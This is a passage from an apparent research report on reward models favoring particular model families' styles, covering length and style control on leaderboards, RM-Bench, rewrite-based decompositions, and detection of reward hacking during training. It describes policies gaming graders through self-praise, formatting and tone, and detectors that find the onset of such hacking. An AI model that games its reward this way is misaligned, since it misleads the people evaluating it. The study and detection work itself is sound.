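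This explains shared ideas better than shared style. Synthetic data often repeats a teacher model's habits thousands of times, far more than five to seven. Recent pretraining text may also contain chatbot answers, so a base model's favorites could partly come from another model. Fortier and colleagues suggest a related explanation for why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

The evidence that synthetic data passes on style is more direct. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Gemma families on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the models' outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. When they instead trained two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, a classifier told the copies' outputs apart with 98.9% accuracy. Training on the same model's outputs can therefore make different families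 write alike without any reward.

The source of the synthetic data also affects how much a model repeats itself. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3 through training. The Think version learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, and the Instruct version then learned from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks:

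| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss in variety came from fine-tuning, before any grader scored the model. Some of that loss was an improvement, because it removed wrong answers. The RL-Zero result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce variety much, but most of those models were trained on math, code or following instructions, where a style preference has less influence. Outputs became less varied in meaning, while variety in wording stayed level or rose.

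A human preference for typical answers could cause convergence even if no two developers shared a grader. Suppose people give an answer a small bonus for being typical, equal to α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. If everything else is equal, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

When α equals β, this squares each probability before rescaling. If a model compares time to a river in 60% of its responses, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 10%, those shares would become 78%, 20% and 2%. Every model that started with a preference for rivers would develop a stronger one without copying another model. Neither Fortier and colleagues nor Karouzos and colleagues measured whether people have such a preference. A river is also one of the oldest metaphors for time, so models may simply reflect what people write.

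Shared graders could plausibly make models' outputs more alike, because reward models trained on the same preference data agree closely, and all five that Fein and colleagues tested favored text typical of the same Qwen model. The best available evidence comes from two open training pipelines, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. GPT models judged some of the preference pairs for Tülu 3 and for OLMo 3's Instruct version, so a shared grader could have contributed. But the Allen Institute developed both pipelines, which may also have shared prompts and other data.

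Over the same stages, the two models came to differ more in their headers, openings and closings. If the graders had been teaching both models one family's style, these features should have converged along with the meaning. The preference stages could still have passed on subtler habits of phrasing that Qiu and colleagues didn't measure. To isolate the graders' effect, researchers could train models from several families against the same grader, train copies against different graders, and see which group ends up more alike.

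## Methods for detecting reward gained through style

To estimate how much reward a policy gained from its style, researchers need to score answers that differ in style but not in content, or approximate that comparison statistically. Similarity between the policy's outputs and the favored model's doesn't show how much the style raised the reward. Most existing methods deal with length and layout, and need some changes to detect a preference for one model family's phrasing.

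### Controlling for length and layout

A regression can estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied one to AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, they fit

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(ΔL / sd) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

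The θ terms are the overall strengths of the two models. ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, sd is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function keeps very large differences from counting much more than large ones. The last term accounts for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

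Suppose that for one prompt the length term is 0.5 and the other terms add up to 0.1. The predicted chance of winning is σ(0.6), or 65%, but without the length term it is σ(0.1), or 52%.

Length control made the benchmark harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, a GPT-4 preview, to give as much detail as possible, its uncorrected win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. With length control, the rates were 51.6% and 41.9%. The corrected ranking also correlated better with human votes on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), at 0.98 instead of 0.94, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

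Some models that fell in the corrected ranking had been optimized against a reward model. One Mistral model, trained with DPO and best-of-16 selection using the reward model PairRM, dropped eight places. An older GPT-4 with much shorter answers rose 20 places. Dubois and colleagues consider these changes consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

Length control can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The true win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a 25.9% win rate at equal length. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the true rate.

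LMArena's style control extends the method to layout. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style features to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks chatbots from people's votes:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4)

Here β is a model's strength after controlling for style. The four z terms compare the answers' length and their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each is a normalized version of (A − B) / (A + B), so a 20-token difference matters more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The γ coefficients are the effects of these features on the votes:

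| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Of the style features, length has the largest effect. In an otherwise even match, one extra unit of normalized length raises the chance of winning to about 56%. The apparent effect of one feature depends on which others the regression includes. For example, the coefficient for lists falls by almost three-quarters once length is included, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

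With all four features controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The drops don't prove that the votes for the smaller models were undeserved. As LMSYS points out, working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, and controlling for length would then remove credit for some real quality.

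Researchers could fit a similar regression to the rewards from a training run, with a separate baseline for each prompt and a coefficient for each checkpoint (a saved version of the policy). The checkpoint coefficients would estimate how much reward rose with style held constant. Researchers could account for family style by adding the panel-relative likelihood that Fein and colleagues used.

However, the regression works only if style varies among each model's answers. If every GPT answer has a certain rhythm and no other model's answers do, no number of votes can separate the effect of the rhythm from the effect of GPT's quality. A policy partway through training is easier to study, because some of its answers will have the favored style and others won't.

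### The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it promoted the Maverick model's high LMArena ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the ranking belonged to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. With style control on, that version ranked fifth. The standard version of Maverick later entered the leaderboard and ranked 32nd.

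LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. Meta had named the model "Experimental", and according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena didn't specifically forbid customized versions.

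The original style control didn't cover emojis or tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added both, using a Gemini model to classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in the new ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose.

This case shows that a model can rank much higher than its standard version while writing in a style that voters tend to like. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from style, because the two versions may also have differed in the quality of their answers. It also doesn't show whether Meta trained the experimental version against a reward model, or whether that version's style resembled that of another model family.

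The fall from second to fifth is also weak evidence by itself, since small changes can reorder models with similar scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena.

### Matching correct and incorrect answers

Another way to detect a style bias is to give a grader a correct answer in a plain style and an incorrect one in an elaborate style. Benchmarks that don't control for style can hide such a bias or even reward it. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the correct math answers in the original RewardBench often have the result in a box, while the incorrect ones have it after a heading. This favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preference data.

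Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a benchmark of 1,327 prompts with a correct and an incorrect answer to each. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and then produced three versions of each one: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine pairs per prompt. The benchmark reports three scores:

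- Easy accuracy covers the three pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal accuracy covers the three pairs in which both answers have the same style.
- Hard accuracy covers the three pairs in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

For a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the incorrect sentence's score to 4.66. The mistake had lowered the score by only 0.01, so the added clause was enough to rank the incorrect sentence above the correct one.

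If style had no effect, all three accuracies would be about the same. In practice, they often differ a lot:

| Reward model | Scores reported in | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2026 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

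The 2026 scores come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026). *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports a similar hard accuracy, 70.7, for a 32-billion-parameter reward model that can write out its reasoning. In 2024, the reward model with the best average score did worse than chance on the hard pairs. Reward models have improved since then, but the newer Skywork models still do much better when the correct answer is also the more elaborate one.

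Hard accuracy alone can be a misleading indicator of style bias. SOLAR and the larger Qwen-based model have almost the same hard accuracy, but SOLAR did worse on the easy pairs than on the hard ones, so it apparently favors plainer answers. A policy trained against it might learn to be terse. The difference between easy and hard accuracy is a better indicator, and whether it is positive or negative shows which style the model favors.

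Liu and colleagues also tested whether hard accuracy predicts the style bias of a trained policy. They took four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and the four policies trained against them with PPO. They compared each policy's score on Arena-Hard with and without style control. Policies trained against reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat prompts lost less of their score when the benchmark controlled for style.

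Premise 2 depends on this kind of link, but four reward models are too few to establish it. If hard accuracy had no effect, four policies would still fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The preference datasets also differed in content, so something other than style bias could have caused the pattern.

Another problem with RM-Bench as a test for style-driven reward gain is that its concise versions contain less information. On chat prompts, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones with Markdown average 489, so a grader might reasonably value some of the extra content despite the error. Comparing only the two detailed versions, with and without Markdown, would better isolate the effect of layout.

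The other problem is that both answers in most RM-Bench pairs come from GPT-4o, so a preference for GPT's phrasing would usually benefit both. A reward model can therefore do well on the benchmark and still favor one model family's style. Detecting that would require versions of each answer in several families' styles. Even then, a fixed set of pairs may not resemble what a policy writes after training.

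### Rewriting answers in a neutral style

Researchers can apply a similar test to the policy's own answers. They have another model rewrite answers from before and after training in one neutral style, then score the originals and the rewrites with the training grader. If R_0 and R_1 are the average rewards before and after training, and N_0 and N_1 are the averages for the rewrites, the gain splits into two parts:

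content gain = N_1 − N_0

style gain = (R_1 − N_1) − (R_0 − N_0)

The two parts add up to the total gain, R_1 − R_0. If rewriting lowers every score by the same amount, the loss cancels out.

The shared style doesn't have to be neutral. If a GPT model rewrites the outputs of both checkpoints and the grader favors GPT's style, both sets of rewrites get about the same bonus, so the difference between their scores can still measure content. The estimate may depend on the chosen style, though, if the grader notices mistakes more easily in plain prose than in polished prose. Using two rewriters from different model families would help show whether it does.

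Changes in content are a bigger problem. Suppose the starting policy claims that water boils at 90°C at sea level, the trained policy gives the correct figure, and the rewriter corrects the first answer. The rewrites then look equally good, and the method wrongly counts the improvement as style. The same happens if the rewriter drops useful details that only the trained policy included. Researchers can check for this by comparing the share of correct answers before and after rewriting and by asking blinded readers whether the meaning has changed.

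Incomplete rewriting has the opposite effect, because the method counts the bonus from any traces of the favored style left in the later answers as content. This is a realistic concern, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could still identify the model behind most paraphrased answers.

Liu et al. and Li et al. have used parts of this method. Both had a model rewrite answers in plainer styles, but neither used the rewrites to divide a policy's reward gain during training.

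### Comparing the training grader with other evidence

If a policy's gain comes from one grader's particular preferences, the gain should shrink when an evaluator that doesn't share those preferences scores the answers.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) show in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* why the choice of evaluator matters. They used online DPO to train models to write stories, with judges that compared pairs of stories. Their reference for quality was a "Gold" judge, a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes. Its predictions matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges on the Gold judge's choices and used those smaller judges to train the story-writing models. All the judges and story-writing models were Qwen3 models.

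Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the Gold judge more often on the Reddit stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, policies trained against the direct judges received higher ratings from the Gold judge, which also answered directly.

Those ratings may partly reflect a preference the judges share. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best checkpoint had the same opening line. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to their original models' preferences when stories no longer resemble the training data. They did not test this, but if it is true, a policy could raise its score with both judges without writing better stories.

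A small check used a different judge, Qwen3-235B, on 40 prompts from each of two settings. On the usual Elo scale, the Gold ratings implied that the direct judges' policies would win about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 83% in the other. They won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, or 52.5% overall, which is consistent with no difference. The new judge used different instructions, so this result doesn't prove that the Gold judge was wrong. The new judge was also another Qwen3 model, so agreement between the two would not have ruled out a family preference.

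A better reference grader would have a different base model and different preference data from the judge under test, and it wouldn't be trained on that judge's labels. But even unrelated graders can favor the same style. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, for example, all favored Qwen2.5-7B's style. Agreement between graders from different model families therefore makes it less likely that a reward gain came from style, but doesn't rule it out.

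Graders can also disagree because one of them is less reliable. When Dubois and colleagues changed AlpacaEval's judge from GPT-4 to Mistral Large, Mistral Large's win rate against the GPT-4 baseline rose from 32.7% to 45.5%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 19.3% to 28.9%. The first increase could reflect self-preference, but a judge that often chooses at random would raise both win rates, because it would move every win rate toward 50%. Researchers should therefore check how well each grader distinguishes between answers of known quality before comparing the two.

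Style can bias human raters too. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities improved evaluations by language models but made no significant difference for crowdworkers. Human ratings are more informative when the raters have enough time and expertise to check the content.

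Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes two rankings, introduced in July 2026, that supplement human votes. One also considers factual accuracy, which could expose a model whose appeal is mostly style. The other uses reward models trained on Arena users' votes, and these models may simply learn the voters' tastes.

Scores on tasks with checkable answers don't depend on taste, and they can differ from an LLM judge's ranking. In their work on rubric-based reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues deliberately trained one policy with a judge that rewarded self-praise. On IFBench, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, that policy scored 23.7, while a policy trained without the added bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the other one 8.5. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have picked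 the wrong policy. But checkable tasks can't cover the open-ended requests where style probably matters most.

### Detecting hacking during training

Wang and colleagues ran that experiment as part of a larger study of when reward hacking starts. To know the right answer in advance, they added a bias to an ordinary judge:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a certain tone (such as closing with good wishes), self-praise and a three-part format. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and HealthBench, a dataset of medical questions.

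This gave eight combinations of feature and dataset, and hacking occurred in six. Wang and colleagues defined its onset as the first step at which the training reward had risen far enough above the ordinary score and the feature was common enough among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

They also measured whether the feature went along with good answers early in training. An odds ratio above 1 means that successful answers had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones did:

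| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |

Policies generally found a feature sooner if it already accompanied good answers, presumably because training reinforced both together. If that holds for a model family's style, a policy would adopt the style earliest where it accompanies quality, which is also where researchers would find it hardest to separate the two.

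The last column comes from a detector that Wang and colleagues built from a language model with tools for analyzing training logs. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the ordinary judge's score or the added bonus. The detector compared early and late answers, proposed a shortcut that the policy might be using, measured how common it was, and searched for the step where its frequency began to rise sharply.

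The best version of the detector misjudged the onset of hacking by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where hacking developed slowly and the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. In the other five runs, the average error was about 8 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had an average error of 33 steps when it used the same underlying model. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards did not help.

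These results show that comparing answers over time can reveal a shortcut even when the reward curve doesn't. They don't measure the detector's false alarm rate, because the evaluation included only the six runs with hacking. The features were also much easier to describe than a family's style. An agent can count self-praise or a repeated word, but it might not notice hundreds of small shifts in phrasing.

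The ordinary judge has biases too. If Qwen3.5-27B already favors Qwen's style, that preference is included in the score treated as unbiased, so the measured gap doesn't capture it. The same setup could test this report's central claim more directly if b depended on whether a classifier attributed the answer to a chosen model family.

### A worked example

The following example, with invented numbers, combines several of these methods. A developer trains a policy for 600 steps against a reward model that may favor model family G. At four checkpoints, the policy answers the same 500 held-out prompts, and a model from an unrelated family rewrites every answer in one plain style. The reward model and an independent grader score both versions, and a classifier estimates how many of the originals read like G's text.

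The developer first checks the tools. Rewriting leaves the share of correct answers unchanged. On a separate set of plainly written answers, both graders score correct answers higher than incorrect ones by the same average margin, so a point means roughly the same for each. The results are:

| | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training grader, originals | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
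| Training grader, rewrites | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Independent grader, originals | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Independent grader, rewrites | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Originals classified as G | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The training reward rises by 1.5 points, while the score for the rewrites rises by 0.8, which is the estimated content gain. The remaining 0.7 points, or 47% of the total, are the style gain. The independent grader's scores show the same content gain but a style gain of only 0.1, so most of the style gain is specific to the training grader.

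Comparing checkpoints shows when the source of the gain changed. Between steps 0 and 200, content accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6 points gained. Between steps 400 and 600, the training reward rises by another 0.3 while both graders' scores for the rewrites stay flat. This last stage fits Wang and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, although the run as a whole does not. Releasing the checkpoint from step 400 would probably be better.

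To test whether G's style is responsible, the developer measures how much reward each answer loses when rewritten. At every checkpoint, answers classified as G lose 1.2 points on average and the others lose 0.2. The share of G-like answers rose by 70 percentage points, which would add 0.7 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.7 points, matching the whole style gain. But G-like answers may also be longer or have more lists. The developer can repeat the test with rewrites that change the phrasing but keep the length and layout. If the loss for G-like answers shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4, most of the bonus was for length and layout, which G shares with many other models.

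Training might also have moved the policy toward G for reasons other than the grader's preference for G. To check this, the developer trains a second policy from the same starting point, against a grader of similar ability that doesn't favor G. If 30% of the second policy's answers end up G-like, then only 50 of the 70 percentage points in the first run are due to the choice of grader. At one point of reward per G-like answer, that accounts for 0.5 of the 0.7 points of reward. The developer would need to repeat both runs with different random seeds before relying on that figure, because using 500 prompts reduces the noise in the scores but not the variation between training runs.

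## Why removing one style bias can create another

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates a style can retrain it on better data or correct its scores. Either fix can create another style bias, because the features of an answer are correlated. Long answers tend to contain more hedging, for example, so changing how a reward model scores length can also change how confident the policy sounds.

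### Removing a direction from a reward model

Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. Its last layer converts these into the score. If a feature such as length shifts the activations in a consistent direction, researchers can estimate that direction and remove it. Fein and colleagues average the activations of answers that have the feature, subtract the average for answers that lack it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then correct the activations h of any new answer:

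h′ = h − (p · h) p

In an invented example with two activations, an answer has h = (2, 1) and the length direction is p = (0.6, 0.8). The last layer adds the first activation to half of the second, so the score is 2.5. Since p · h = 2, removing the length direction subtracts 2p from h, which gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6) and a new score of 0.5. The length direction had therefore contributed 2 of the 2.5 points. If the last layer had given that direction no weight, removing it would not have changed the score.

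To find a real length direction, Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to grade-school math problems, about 170 words long on average, and had a model expand them to about 480 words. They then checked how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length:

| Reward model | Short correct solution, before → after | Long correct solution, before → after |
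|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The old DeBERTa model chose long solutions because they were long, and without that bias its choices were no better than chance. The four newer models instead scored correct solutions too low when they were long. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap for all five models.

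The method also worked for expressed uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and removing the direction eliminated almost all of that penalty. But the correction also made the four newer models more likely to score a needlessly hedged answer above a direct one. On questions they could answer, they scored the direct version of a correct answer higher at least 84% of the time before the correction and between 55% and 77% of the time after it, depending on the model and dataset.

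A correction can also help on one kind of text and hurt on another. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalized long math solutions but tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2. Removing the length direction reduced the math penalty but raised the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44. Average accuracy on that benchmark across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When Fein and colleagues used the corrected models to select the best of 64 answers, the correction usually brought the correlation between length and reward closer to zero.

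### Is family style too entangled to remove?

Fein and colleagues don't expect this method to work for a model family's style, because the way style and content are entangled varies by prompt, so no single direction could isolate the style. For example, if a family's answers usually show their working, a direction that separates them from other answers may also separate careful reasoning from guesses.

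A similar problem had appeared with sycophancy. Removing a direction for agreement with the user lowered the rate at which the reward model Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted false suggestions on one benchmark from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered the rate at which the model accepted corrections when it was wrong and the user was right, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

For style, the evidence comes from a separability test. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell two groups of answers apart from the reward model's activations. They then removed the direction that the classifier used and trained a new one on what remained. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random answer from one group a higher score than a random answer from the other, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the ranges across the five reward models:

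| Feature | AUC at first | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with false or true user claims | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Removing one direction lowered the AUC for style to between 0.53 and 0.62, closer to chance than some of the results for length, which Fein and colleagues consider easy to correct. This doesn't fit well with their reading of the style result as a sign of complexity, which they base on the classifiers detecting style while no single direction captured it fully. If style were spread over many directions, a new classifier should still find it after the removal of one. The clearer difference between style and length is that style was harder to detect even before the removal.

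The test doesn't show whether a nonlinear classifier could still find style after the removal. It also can't show how much style affects the reward, since the last layer may not use information that a classifier can find. The paper doesn't explain how it labeled answers for style or report what happens to rewards or accuracy when the style direction is removed. The claim that a linear correction can't work for family style is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

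### Why a fixed test can't certify a fix

Even after a correction removes the bias it targets, training still pushes the policy toward higher reward, which the policy may now get in another way. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Researchers can miss it if they measure and correct the bias only on a fixed set of test answers (the audit distribution) and never check the answers the policy writes after training (the policy-induced distribution).

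A typical correction starts with a regression of the reward on several features of the answers in the audit set. Researchers then subtract the contribution of the unwanted feature:

corrected reward = reward − g × feature

Here g is the feature's coefficient in the regression. Repeating the regression on the same answers after the correction gives a coefficient of zero for the feature and leaves the others unchanged. The correction therefore passes this test whatever happens in training.

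Lamparth and colleagues classify the real outcome by comparing a policy trained against the corrected reward with one trained against the original:

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score computed on the audit set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

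The proof constructs a case where all four outcomes look identical. Suppose each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit set, the three features are uncorrelated. The same reward model is then used with four starting policies, whose answers differ only in how the features go together. Under a KL penalty with weight β, removing the reward for length has these effects:

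change in average confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / β

change in average quality = −Cov(length, quality) / β

The covariances are over the starting policy's answers, which the audit set doesn't contain. With β = 1 and each feature scaled to a variance of 1, the four policies could be:

| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
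|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Policy C's longer answers hedge more and are slightly better, so the original reward for length also kept the policy less confident and improved its answers. When the correction removes that reward, the policy becomes more confident and less accurate. But the audit set, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so any score based only on them must also be the same.

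In the original proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, which makes confidence fall for policies B and C. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as substitution, so their term can include cases where another bias shrinks.

The proof assumes normally distributed features and linear rewards to get exact formulas. Its more important assumption is that the audit set differs from the starting policy's own answers. If researchers audit those answers and know β, they can estimate the outcome before training by giving more weight to the answers that training would favor. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

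The theorem shows that a fixed test can fail, but not how often it does. Such tests still carry some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who used PPO to train policies against ten reward models of varying accuracy. The reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well the policies performed. A fixed test can also miss an improvement. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a reward model to be more consistent, which changed its accuracy on preference tests by at most one point. Human raters still found the policy trained against it more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%.

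Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring the policies before and after the correction is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, which is by how quality and the other biases change in the policies' answers. In practice, researchers need a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of the biases to track, and a bias that isn't on the list can still grow unnoticed.

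### The length penalty experiment

To show substitution in a real training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models from the style study. They subtracted a penalty for length:

training reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

The experiment used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each, for 12 runs of 600 steps. At λ = 8, an answer 100 tokens longer needed 8 more points from the reward model to break even.

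The penalty shortened answers as intended, from an average of 204 tokens without a penalty to 188 at λ = 4 and 170 at λ = 8. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. But accuracy on the open-ended factual questions of TriviaQA fell from 56% without a penalty to 41% at λ = 8. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less predictive of whether its answers were correct, with AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the original model on these measures, so the penalty caused the changes rather than reinforcement learning in general.

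It is less certain that the policy replaced length with confidence to earn reward. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so the overconfidence may have come mostly from the drop in accuracy. The penalty could have harmed accuracy directly, perhaps by discouraging the policy from writing down facts that help it reach an answer. That would be closer to overcorrection. The experiment also used only one policy model and one reward model.

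Correlations between biases don't reliably predict which bias will grow when another is penalized. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people asking whether they had behaved badly. Answers siding with the user were about 125 characters shorter than others. In the training runs, however, a length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users, although favoring shorter answers might have been expected to increase sycophancy.

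Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published papers on reducing biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to confirm success by their standard:

- Five had some setting in which true quality fell, though for two of them this appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues reran the methods with best-of-N selection.
- Twelve found that the resulting answers improved, but didn't track a stated set of other biases.
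- Thirteen didn't measure the change in quality on a policy's answers.

One of the two rerun methods, the linear removal from Fein and colleagues, still improved quality for four of the five reward models. The survey shows that researchers rarely look for substitution, but it doesn't show that most corrections cause it. None of the 30 papers measured the confidence of the policy's answers.

### What this could mean for family style

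Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty, so applying their result to family style is an inference. Suppose a reward model favors a model family whose answers have many lists, a few stock openings and a certain rhythm. A developer penalizes the lists and stock openings because they are easy to count. The rhythm is still rewarded, so the policy can keep moving toward the family's style by imitating its rhythm.

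A penalty on lists may strengthen or weaken the favored family's phrasing, depending on the starting policy. If the policy's answers with lists also tend to have that phrasing, the penalty should reduce both. If lists replace sentences where the phrasing would appear, the penalty should make the phrasing more common. A benchmark of other models' answers may not show which case applies.

GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group of answers could add to the problem. Suppose a group has eight equally good answers. Half of them have lists, which earn 0.5 points, and half have the family's phrasing, which earns 0.1, with all four combinations equally common:

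| | Standard deviation of reward | Phrasing bonus after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| With the bonus for lists | 0.255 | 0.39 |
| After removing the bonus for lists | 0.05 | 2.0 |

The correction hasn't changed the bonus for phrasing, but that bonus now has about five times as much influence on training in this group. The effect would be much smaller in a group where the answers differed in quality.

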